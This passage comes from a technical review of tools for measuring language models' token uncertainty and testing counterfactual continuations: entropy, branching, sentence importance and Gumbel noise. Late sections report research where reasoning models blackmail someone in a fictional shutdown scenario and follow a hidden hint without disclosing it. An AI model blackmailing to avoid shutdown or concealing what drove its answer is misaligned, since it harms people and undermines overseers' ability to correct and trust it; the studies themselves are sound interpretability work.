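Entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by how likely each token is. For the toy step it is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 1.65 bits. Since 2 to the power 1.65 is about 3.1, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Entropy is the same whether the sampler picks "tea" or "glue", so it can't identify a bad draw. It also depends on when the software measures it. After a temperature of 0.5 is applied, the toy step's entropy falls to 1.17 bits.

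Sequence perplexity turns the average surprisal of a whole text back into an effective number of choices:

perplexity = exp( (1/(T−1)) Σ_(t=2)^T −log p_t(y_t) )

T is the number of tokens, and the logarithm is natural. Esmaeili's formula starts at the second token, which makes little difference in a long text but a large one in a very short text. For a two-token text with probabilities 0.30 and 0.90, the formula gives 1.11, while including both tokens would give 1.92.

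Perplexity can easily hide a single bad token. A text with 99 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and one at 0.01 has a perplexity of about 1.06, close to the minimum of 1. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) describes the same problem with average entropy. Whether a program works may depend on a few tokens, and averaging dilutes them, so the paper's method scores a program by its most uncertain positions. The simplest version takes the single highest entropy:

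U(y) = max_t H(y_t)

This avoids the dilution, but a longer program is more likely to contain at least one very uncertain token, and that token may be something harmless, such as a variable name.

### Grouping tokens by code structure

Programmers think in expressions and lines more than in tokens, so TokenScope can combine its measures over larger pieces of code. It uses Tree-Sitter, which parses code into a tree of nested parts. Users can view the measures by token, expression (such as a function call), statement, line or block (such as the body of a loop).

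Token boundaries often don't match the parser's boundaries. For instance, one token may cover the end of a name and the bracket after it. When several parts of the code overlap a token, TokenScope assigns the token to the part with the highest preset priority, so a name takes precedence over punctuation.

A line view helps a developer decide where to look first, but averaging over the line can again hide a single low-probability token. If nine tokens on a line have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.10, the average is 0.90.

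The structural analysis currently works only for Python, and the parser may fail on incomplete or invalid code, which is often what a developer wants to examine. The analysis therefore suits a finished function better than one the model is still writing.

TokenScope as a whole needs a decoder-only autoregressive model that exposes token probabilities and attention weights, which rules out most commercial services. It also runs more slowly than software built for deployment. Esmaeili demonstrates the features on a sorting function but reports no user study, so there is no evidence yet on whether TokenScope helps people find mistakes.

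### LLMbench and position 26

LLMbench, Berry's program for close reading, shows similar numbers for prose. It highlights tokens with a probability below roughly 70%, in colours that deepen from pale yellow to red as the probability falls. Clicking a token lists the candidates at that position. Other views plot entropy as a line or as a three-dimensional landscape with peaks where the model was most uncertain, and a grid of coloured cells shows every token's probability.

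The "Uncertain" button takes the reader to positions with high entropy, "Forks" to positions where the chosen token had a probability below 70%, and "Diverge" to positions where two models chose different tokens. Berry's comparison of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on the Calvino essay had 399 uncertain positions, 174 forks and 281 divergences.

The first and last counts aren't very selective. Gemini's answer had 399 tokens, so "Uncertain" apparently ranks every position, not just the unusual ones. GPT-4o's answer had 287 tokens, and "Diverge" counted 281 of them. Once two answers begin differently, tokens at the same position rarely match. The models also divide text into tokens differently, as Berry acknowledges.

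Berry's main example is position 26. Gemini had written that the essay "explores the intersection of humanity and technology, particularly", and the sampler picked "concerning", with a probability of 11.76%. The other listed candidates were "the" (15.11%), "through" (13.91%), "in" (12.80%) and "themes" (11.76%). LLMbench reported an entropy of 2.315 bits. At the same position in its answer, GPT-4o chose "and" (49.27%) over a full stop (37.19%), and the entropy was 1.567 bits.

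Berry points out that, of the alternatives, "through" would have kept roughly the same meaning, while "the" would have changed the grammar of the sentence. GPT-4o's choice was closer to a decision about whether to end the sentence. Readers can't see these differences from the numbers alone, and Berry leaves the interpretation to them.

### Entropy from an incomplete list

The figure of 2.315 bits is too low. It is the entropy of the five listed candidates after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 100%, but those five hold only 65.3% of the total probability. Five candidates can't have an entropy above log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, so 2.315 is close to the highest value this calculation could give.

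None of the unlisted tokens can have a probability above 11.76%, or it would be in the top five, so the missing 34.7% covers at least three tokens. Including them brings the true entropy to at least 2.99 bits. GPT-4o's figure is nearly right because its five candidates hold 99.7% of the probability. The two models therefore differed more at this position than LLMbench's figures show.

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) put all the missing probability into one extra token called "other". In the toy example, if a service returned only "tea" and "coffee", rescaling their probabilities would give an entropy of 0.95 bits. Adding "other" with a probability of 0.20 gives 1.49 bits, much closer to the true 1.65. Toney-Wails and Wails note that this method still underestimates entropy whenever "other" stands for several tokens. For Gemini's position 26, the method would give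 2.44 bits.

The error is largest where the distribution is widest, which is where people most want to know the entropy.

### Why an improbable token may be right

A token often has a low probability only because there were several good ways to continue. In another Gemini answer that Berry analysed, the token with the highest entropy was "the", which has almost no bearing on whether the answer is accurate. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of naming a variable in a program. Many names would work, so each has a low probability, which a programmer may mistake for a sign of an error.

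Semantic entropy deals with this problem by comparing meanings instead of tokens. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect invented answers. The software generates several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy over the groups:

H_semantic = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of the answers with meaning c. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times, and it answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" three times. The entropy over the three wordings is 1.57 bits, but the semantic entropy is 0. If the model answered Paris five times and Lyon five times, the semantic entropy would be 1 bit, however it phrased the answers.

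According to Toney-Wails and Wails, the 2023 version outperformed existing measures on two question sets, TriviaQA and CoQA. But it requires several complete answers, so it can't colour individual tokens as the model writes them. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also gets a score of 0.

### Probability and chance

Some questions should produce an uncertain answer. If a user asks a model to pick a playing card at random, each card should have a probability of 1/52, or about 0.019. On a heatmap, this correct behaviour would appear as high uncertainty and could be mistaken for a problem.

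Toney-Wails and Wails tested GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model on ten prompts of this kind, including a coin flip, a die roll and a random Shakespeare play. They ran each prompt five times as it stood and five times with an explicit instruction such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every response was a valid outcome, but the probabilities were far from those of a real coin or die:

| With the explicit instruction | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek | Correct entropy (bits) | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
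|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 | 2.58 | 0.447 | 1.16 |
| Random card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 | 5.70 | 3.49 | 0.061 |

Both models answered "heads" to all ten coin prompts and "4" to all ten die prompts. Asking DeepSeek to pick a card uniformly at random made its choice less random, raising the average probability of the chosen card from 0.6 to 0.994. Both models could describe the correct distributions when asked about the theory.

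So a probability of 0.999 for "heads" measures how likely the model is to write "heads", not how likely the coin is to land that way. The study is small, but the log-probabilities describe the distribution directly, so the result doesn't depend on counting ten coin flips.

Without the word "fair" in the prompt, DeepSeek's average reported probability for its chosen die roll was only 0.3, yet it answered "4" every time. If the service had sampled from the reported probabilities, the chance of ten 4s in a row across the two prompts would have been less than 1 in 2,000. The service may have sampled from a different distribution than the one it reported.

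### How training and position change the scale

The same entropy can also mean different things in different models. Yang and colleagues measure the effective number of next tokens with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token:

B = exp( (1/N) H(Y_1, …, Y_N | x) )

H is the entropy of the whole output and N is its length. The largest reported drop after training on instructions and human preferences is from 12 plausible tokens to 1.2 at the start of an answer, or from about 3.6 bits per token to 0.3. A threshold that flags a few unusual tokens in the trained model might therefore flag nearly everything in the original one. The drop also isn't evidence that the trained model is right more often, because it may only have learned to open its answers in a standard way.

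The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer. Yang and colleagues replaced parts of the preceding text to find out why, and attributed most of the decline to the model conditioning on its own output, whatever the task. Inserting something unexpected can raise the branching factor. A probability of 0.6 may therefore be ordinary in the first line of an answer but unusual on the second page.

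Yang and colleagues also gave base models, which haven't had the extra training on instructions and preferences, a short opening in the style of models that have, such as "Sure". This alone caused a rapid drop in uncertainty. They suggest that the extra training mostly steers models towards predictable paths that already existed. A long run of high-confidence tokens in a heatmap may therefore result from the first few words.

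### Do highlights help programmers?

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether highlighting improbable tokens helps people correct code. They recruited 30 employees of a large US technology company. Half had more than five years' experience with Python, and 16 had never used an AI code-completion tool.

Each participant had up to ten minutes to correct each of three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model. One program had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and the third had highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended to change. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and which program got which type of highlighting.

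To create the third version, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same code, with six working on each task. This version highlighted a token if at least four of the six had edited it. The researchers then set the probability threshold so that both versions highlighted about the same amount of text, 205 characters for low probability and 203 for likely edits.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
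|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens edited | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Other tokens edited | 20.7% | 19.1% | 12.9% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over plain code. Participants were about a minute faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted, a statistically significant difference. The advantage of highlighting likely edits over plain code was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed looked large but weren't significant, and 30 people are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The ten-minute limit may also have hidden differences, since the average participant used nearly all of it.

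The highlighted code shows why probability did badly. Codex had used "end" as a keyword and written "true" and "false" without capitals, none of which is valid in Python, but these tokens weren't improbable enough to be highlighted. Other languages use "end" this way, so perhaps the model had switched to another language's style and then kept using it. In a program that converts numbers to base 7, the low-probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", while the likely-edit highlights marked only the extra "0" that caused the failures.

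That comparison favours the likely-edit highlights, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. The experiment shows that well-placed highlights can save time, but not that software could place them as well in a new program. Even these highlights were imperfect. Deleting the "0" made the base 7 program pass every test the participants could run, but the program still failed in one unusual case.

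In interviews, participants preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. They also wanted explanations for the highlighting and control over its threshold.

Later work mostly builds on this result without repeating the experiment. *HiLDe* (2025) cites a finding that highlights alone give no advantage, and presents a code editor extension that shades uncertain tokens in red and also lets programmers explore what the model could have written instead. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) tries to improve the scores themselves. It uses incorrect programs paired with small repairs to study confidence scores for individual lines and tokens. The aim is calibration, meaning that about 70% of the tokens with a score of 0.70 should be right.

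*Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites seemingly contrary evidence from an earlier study of code completion. In that study, high-entropy tokens were significantly more likely to be wrong across several models.

Both results can be true. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens and a tool highlights 100 of them. If 10% of the highlighted tokens are wrong and 1% of the others are, a highlighted token is ten times as likely to be an error. But 90 of the 100 highlights are false alarms, and 9 of the 19 errors are not highlighted. Such a score could be useful to software that checks every highlighted token automatically, but a programmer using it could waste time checking correct tokens.

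### Which services return log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read the full probability distribution over possible next tokens. Commercial services return probabilities for at most a short list of tokens, and as of late 2026 many of their newest models return no probabilities.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lets developers request up to 20 alternatives at each position, though the response may contain fewer. However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the log-probability settings unless the reasoning effort is "none", which turns off the hidden reasoning that the model otherwise writes before its answer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that setting. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject it too. Developers can therefore get log-probabilities only from models in the GPT-6 family that can run without reasoning,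 such as GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The documented rules may not match what developers get. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several earlier models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternative tokens, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when asked for two or more. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4-mini still failed.

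Log-probabilities for a reasoning model's visible answer would be hard to interpret anyway. If the hidden reasoning ends with "so the answer is 12", the model will probably give "12" a probability near 1 in the answer, even if it was uncertain in earlier steps.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025. The announcement, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), overstates what a list of probabilities can show when it describes the model's reasoning as "no longer a black box". The documentation for LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 candidates per step.

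Users have since reported that newer Gemini models don't support log-probabilities. A developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* found that requests that had previously worked with preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro suddenly returned an error that the feature wasn't supported. On the same forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. Another user found in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer programming interface had left out the log-probability settings.

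Anthropic's public interface didn't provide log-probabilities for Claude when Berry described LLMbench in 2026. DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 alternatives per token when Toney-Wails and Wails ran their tests in 2025. Access can also depend on the service that relays requests to the model's provider. Berry notes that one such service, OpenRouter, returned log-probabilities for OpenAI's models but not for most of the open models it offered.

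If a service returns only the chosen token's log-probability, an analyst can still estimate the average entropy of a long text. Yang and colleagues use a theorem showing that, as an output gets longer, the average surprisal of its tokens approaches the average entropy of the distributions they came from. In their tests with a Llama 3 model, the two averages were close even in fairly short outputs. This works only if the sampler drew the tokens from those same distributions. Greedy decoding would make the estimate too low. In the toy example, it always picks "tea", which has a surprisal of 1 bit, while the entropy is 1.65 bits. The estimate is also an average over the whole text, so it can't show where in the text the model was uncertain.

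## Changing a token and continuing the text

To test whether a token mattered, an analyst can replace it in a finished text and have the model continue from that point, which is known as branching. The token's probability doesn't show this, because an uncertain choice may make no difference to what follows and a fairly confident one can commit the model to a mistake.

Esmaeili demonstrates this on TokenScope's sorting function:

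1. The user clicks the token "return" and picks "print" from the list of alternatives. (Typing in other text is also possible.)
2. TokenScope keeps everything before "return" and adds "print".
3. The model continues from this new prefix.
4. A graph shows the old and new versions, joined up to the point where they split.

The change matters to a programmer because a Python function that returns a sorted list passes it to the rest of the program, while one that prints the list only displays it.

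Editing the prompt, as LIT users do, tests how the prompt influences the whole answer. If a developer changes the function's name in the prompt from "sort" to "show_sorted", the model writes a new function in which any token may differ. Branching at "return" keeps the name and the earlier code fixed, so it tests how the choice of that token affects the rest of the answer. It can't explain why the model generated "return" in the first place, which the developer could only test by changing something before it.

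### Trees of alternatives

Beam search creates branches as it generates text. *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that displays these branches as a tree. The user sets k, the number of partial texts the search keeps at each step. Branches the search abandons remain visible. Thicker lines mark more probable tokens, and a label marks the end of the leading branch. The user can edit or remove any token in the tree, or have the model continue from it.

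In one example, a user gives GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the opening "The United States of America" and sets k to 3. The leading branch repeats "of immigrants" over and over. The tree also shows the second-best branch, which the user selects instead.

The beam tree shows only the partial texts that the search kept, so Spinner and colleagues' argument that it represents the search directly and doesn't neglect information holds only for those texts. In the toy example from earlier, a search with k = 2 would show "tea" and "coffee" after "After lunch she made a pot of". It would leave out "soup" and "glue", although a sampler would pick one or the other a fifth of the time. A beam tree therefore can't show how often a model would reach each possible answer. If the text came from random sampling, the tree may not contain it.

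### Why one continuation proves little

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe a model that writes that its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea". Suppose we replace "blue" with "purple", and the new continuation includes a question about the user's favourite colour. The new word may not have caused the question. The sampler draws new random numbers for each continuation, so the question might also have appeared if we had kept "blue" and let the model continue a second time.

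Greedy decoding removes this problem, since the same prefix always gives the same continuation, apart from rounding errors. But it produces only one continuation for each token, and sampling might rarely produce that one.

A better approach is to generate many continuations from each version and compare how often they end in each answer. The table gives invented counts for a maths problem about a family's spending on milk. The model originally wrote "week", and the analyst replaces it with "day".

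| Final answer | 30 continuations after "week" | 30 continuations after "day" |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 24 | 9 |
| $84 | 6 | 18 |
| Other | 0 | 3 |

The token's effect is the difference between the two distributions of answers. One common measure is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|

Here P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of continuations that end in answer a. The shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for "week", and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for "day", so the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.5. The replacement moved half of the probability to other answers.

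A token that has a large effect on the answer may still be one the model rarely chooses. If the model gave "week" a probability of 0.90 and "day" 0.10, its overall chance of answering $84 was 0.90 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.24, only slightly more than the 0.2 after "week". The shares are also rough estimates, since a share estimated from 30 continuations has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

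### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used this approach to look for "forking tokens", where a different choice would greatly change the outcome. GPT-3.5 answered 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every position in each answer, the researchers took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and had GPT-3.5 write 30 continuations from each. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answers. The researchers then averaged over the alternative tokens:

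o_t = Σ_w p(w | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) · o_(t,w)

In this formula, o_(t,w) is the distribution of final answers when token w is at position t. Plotting o_t against t shows how the likely final answer changes as the language model writes, and a statistical model detects sudden jumps.

It found at least one jump in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and in 43% of answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The share was between 27% and 32% for two maths tasks and a set of multi-step factual questions, 7% for short stories, and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips.

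One factual question involved an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until position 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. By the last token the model seemed about 100% confident, up from about 40% at the start.

Some forks were harder to anticipate. In a maths problem about electricity, the leading answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by", and both answers were wrong.

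The researchers also estimated how likely a whole answer was to avoid every fork. Let h_t be the total probability, at step t, of the alternatives that would greatly change the outcome. The chance of avoiding them all is then

S = Π_t (1 − h_t)

Small risks add up, so if h_t is 1% at each of 200 steps, S is only about 13%. (The paper prints a different formula, under which S would rise over time, but the formula used here fits the falling curves it reports.) The average S ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 across the tasks, so a sampler would usually hit at least one fork.

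These numbers may be too pessimistic. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each continuation by its own probability, although sampling already favours probable continuations. This counts probability twice and can let one or two short texts dominate a batch of 30, which would make the results noisier.

Much larger samples suggest that many of the smaller jumps are noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 exam questions, using 200 continuations per alternative and 1.77 billion tokens in total. With this many samples, the curves became smooth except for sharp changes at a few forks. Most individual tokens therefore made little difference to the answer.

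The error shrank in proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, so halving the error takes four times as many continuations. Two sets of 200 continuations typically differed by a total variation distance of 0.044 when nothing had changed. By the same rule, two sets of 30 would differ by about 0.11. The distance of 0.5 in the milk example is well above that, but a distance of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

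### What branching costs

Suppose an analyst tests 5 alternative tokens at each position in a 500-token answer and generates 30 continuations for each alternative. That makes 500 × 5 × 30 = 75,000 continuations. If every version ends at about the same length as the original, the average continuation has about 250 tokens, so explaining this one answer requires generating almost 19 million tokens.

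The 2024 study needed only about 1 million tokens per answer, costing about $2, partly because few positions have many alternative tokens with a probability above 5%. *Forking Fast* needs fewer continuations because it finds the sudden jumps and averages neighbouring positions between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, this was as accurate as using about 3.3 times as many. But at the largest forks the averaging did slightly worse than the raw data, and testing only every sixteenth token largely missed the forks. The savings are therefore greatest in the parts of a text without large forks.

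An analyst can do all this long after the model has finished, because each branch starts from a prefix of the saved text. The analyst needs the original prompt and tokens, and a model that still runs and accepts a partly written answer.

### Sentences that change the answer

Testing every token is impractical for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, so *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) tested whole sentences. The study used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten difficult maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It took one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

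At the start of each sentence, the researchers had the model write 100 new continuations. The model often wrote the same sentence again in slightly different words, which shows nothing about what would happen without it. They therefore kept only the continuations whose first sentence had a different meaning, as judged by comparing embeddings. The importance of sentence S is

importance(S) = Σ_a P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

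P is the distribution of final answers when a different sentence replaces S, and Q is the distribution when S stays. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the distributions are the same. It is infinite if an answer occurs under P but never under Q, as "other" does in the milk example, so zero counts need adjusting first.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning first led towards 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. Sentence 13 set out a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of correct continuations rose sharply.

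An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This method missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model hadn't yet done the calculation that the sentence led to. It ranked sentences with calculations highest. The two methods measure different things, and letting the model continue is the better test of where a solution changed direction.

The ten problems were chosen because the model sometimes failed them. If the model always solved a problem, no sentence could have much effect on the answer.

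A deleted idea can also return a few sentences later, which makes it look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled again each time the idea came back. They studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. These results give little support for self-preservation as the motive, although someone reading the reasoning might well have inferred it. They don't rule out a motive that the model never wrote down.

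Macar and colleagues also separated the prompt's direct influence from its influence through the text the model had already written. They gave a model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B, and picked 40 solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the solution and generated 100 continuations. The more of the solution they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any single sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, and a search for one decisive token would probably miss them.

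### Branching where the model is uncertain

Developers also use branching to get better answers. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, describe EDEN, a form of beam search that explores more alternatives where the model's entropy is high. The number of branches at step t is

B_t = max(1, B_max · H_t / log V)

rounded to a whole number. H_t is the entropy, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and B_max is the most branches allowed. The toy step has an entropy of 1.65 bits, and the maximum for four tokens is 2 bits. With B_max = 5, it gets 5 × 1.65 / 2 ≈ 4 branches. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens the maximum is about 17 bits, so the same entropy would earn only one branch. The result therefore depends on whether the software counts the whole vocabulary or only a short list of top tokens.

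Evans and colleagues tested EDEN mainly on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Test | Greedy | Beam search, 3 beams | EDEN | EDEN's expansions (beam search: 1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.5% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 598 |
| Harder maths (MATH500) | 27.4% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 840 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 27.0% | 28.8% | 31.3% | 965 |
| Science (SciBench) | 4.9% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 1,018 |

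EDEN's saving in computation is clearer than its gain in accuracy. It scores higher than beam search on three tests, but each difference is within the margin of error.

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that branches only once. The method writes up to 2,048 tokens greedily, finds the position where the model was least confident, generates 32 continuations from there and takes the most common answer. On a set of maths competition problems, Qwen3-8B used 14.2 million tokens and reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 20.2 million tokens and 80.1% when it wrote 32 answers from the beginning. However, a DeepSeek model's accuracy on graduate science questions fell from 66.9% to 62.1%.

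Both methods use uncertainty, which takes little compute to estimate, to find positions where alternatives may be worth exploring. Neither measures a token's effect, because the plausible tokens at an uncertain position may all lead to the same answer. An analyst could use entropy to decide which positions to test first, but would still need to generate the continuations to measure the effect.

### Text the model wouldn't write

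A replacement can be so unlikely that the result reveals little about the model's normal behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the example of a story that begins "Billy woke up in a". "Hotel", "spaceship" and "coconut" would each lead to a different story, but the model would hardly ever write "coconut". The 5% threshold excludes such tokens, but TokenScope lets users type in any text, so they should check the replacement's probability before drawing conclusions from the result.

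Whole sentences have the same problem. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. Their average effect was close to zero. The researchers then had the model itself generate many possible next sentences and inserted one with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail entirely. About a quarter of the sentences from the first method had no visible effect on the next few lines, compared with 11% of those from the second.

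Forced text can therefore make a step look less important than it is. The remedy works only if the model sometimes produces the desired sentence. If it never does, an analyst can force the sentence in, but this tests how the model handles an interruption.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) raises a stronger objection, that branching itself harms the text. It reports that a DeepSeek model did substantially worse on exam questions when it resumed its own answers from the 25th or 200th token, and attributes the drop to the model having committed itself to one line of reasoning. But the described procedure doesn't insert any token from outside the model. If the model draws both the beginning and the new continuation from its usual distribution, the combined texts follow the same distribution as uninterrupted ones, and average accuracy should stay the same. The drop probably has another cause,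 such as different sampling settings or an unrepresentative choice of starting texts. Al-Khalili and colleagues' results are also evidence against a general penalty for branching late.

### What would the same run have said?

Resampling shows what a model tends to write after a change, but not what a particular run would have produced if one token had been different and the random draws had been the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of result interventional and the second counterfactual.

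To answer the counterfactual question, the software has to separate the model's probabilities from the randomness. The Gumbel-max method does this by giving every token in the vocabulary its own random number and picking the token with the highest total:

y_t = argmax_v ( log p_t(v) + u_(t,v) )

Each u is −log(−log r), where r is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. After changing an earlier token, the software recalculates the probabilities but reuses the noise.

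Suppose the sampler chose "coffee" in the toy example, and we replace "lunch" with "supper". The noise and the new probabilities are invented:

| | tea | coffee | soup | glue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after "lunch" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.59 | 0.00 | −1.50 | −3.30 |
| Probability after "supper" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total with the same noise | −0.12 | −1.10 | −2.60 | −3.30 |

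The method picks "coffee" the first time and "tea" the second. It has a property called counterfactual stability, which means the choice can only switch to a token whose probability grew by a larger factor than the original token's. Here, the probability of "tea" rose by a factor of 1.6, while that of "coffee" fell to a third of its earlier value.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step. If they only reused the same seed for the whole text, a continuation that starts partway through would use the random numbers at different steps. Saving the state takes far less space than saving a separate number for each token in the vocabulary.

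In their main example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure that then fades away. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue from there. With new random numbers, the story diverged after a few words. With the original random numbers, the next sentence stayed identical, but Maeve then wished for her lost love and got him back. So a name that seems irrelevant to the plot changed the ending even when the random numbers stayed the same. Across 4,000 replacements in answers from two models, reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original than drawing new ones did.

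The method can also detect effects that don't show up in averages. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama invent 114 people with incomes and other attributes. The median income was the same for men and women. But when they changed a man's sex and kept the noise the same, his income usually stayed the same or fell. Changing a woman's sex usually left her income the same or raised it.

These answers depend on an assumption about how the sampler works. In the dart method from the first section, one random number selects a stretch of a line. The number 0.52 gives "coffee", which covers 0.50 to 0.80. If a change raises "tea" to 0.55 and "coffee" to 0.40, and lowers "soup" to 0.04 and "glue" to 0.01, the same number gives "tea", although the probability of "coffee" grew by the larger factor. The Gumbel-max method would certainly have kept "coffee". Both methods reproduce the model's probabilities exactly,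 so an analyst can't tell from any amount of ordinary output which counterfactual is right, and has to know how the software made the original draw.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) examines how often two versions produce the same token when they share their randomness. The highest possible rate is 1 − TV(P, Q), which is 85% for the two distributions just described. The shared dart gives 76%, and shared Gumbel noise about 82%. The paper recommends maximal coupling, which reaches the limit by using both distributions to make the draw. This method is useful for comparing two versions with as little random variation as possible, but it doesn't show what the original run would have produced unless the original software used the same rule.

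If nobody saved the random noise used to generate a text, an algorithm by Ravfogel and colleagues can infer it from the text. Many sets of random numbers would have produced the same words, so the algorithm draws one such set. The resulting counterfactual is plausible under the Gumbel assumption, but another draw may give a different one. Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to examine edits to a model's internal workings and found that changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated sentences.

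Keeping the noise favours the original wording, which is not always desirable. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this effect to rewrite a student's work for a different target score while keeping it similar to the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token the model first chose. If the model chose "A" and an analyst then swaps options A and B in the question, the noise still favours the letter "A", which now stands for the other option. The noise is also tied to positions in the text, so if the new version gains or loses a word, the noise after that point lines up with different parts of the sentence.

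## Reading a model's internal states while it writes

Branching shows what depended on a token, but not what the model was calculating when it produced that token. Software that runs the model can read those calculations directly. An analyst can usually recompute them later by running the same text through the model again, so reading them live matters most when someone wants to act before the answer is finished.

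Besides the output distribution, each step produces attention weights and hidden states. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer produces 1,024 sets of attention weights and 32 hidden states for every new token. An attention weight can be read directly as the share of one head's attention that goes to one position. A hidden state is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers, so analysts need tools to interpret it. The logit lens converts it into a prediction of the next token. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, converts it into a score for some property, such as whether a name is invented.

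### Attention mass

TokenScope summarises attention weights in a measure that Esmaeili calls attention mass. It is the average weight a token receives from the tokens after it:

AM_h(i) = (1/(N−1)) Σ_(j=i+1)^N A_h(j, i)

A_h(j, i) is the weight that head h gives to token i when the model processes token j, and N is the number of tokens. A graph shows the result for each head and the average over all heads.

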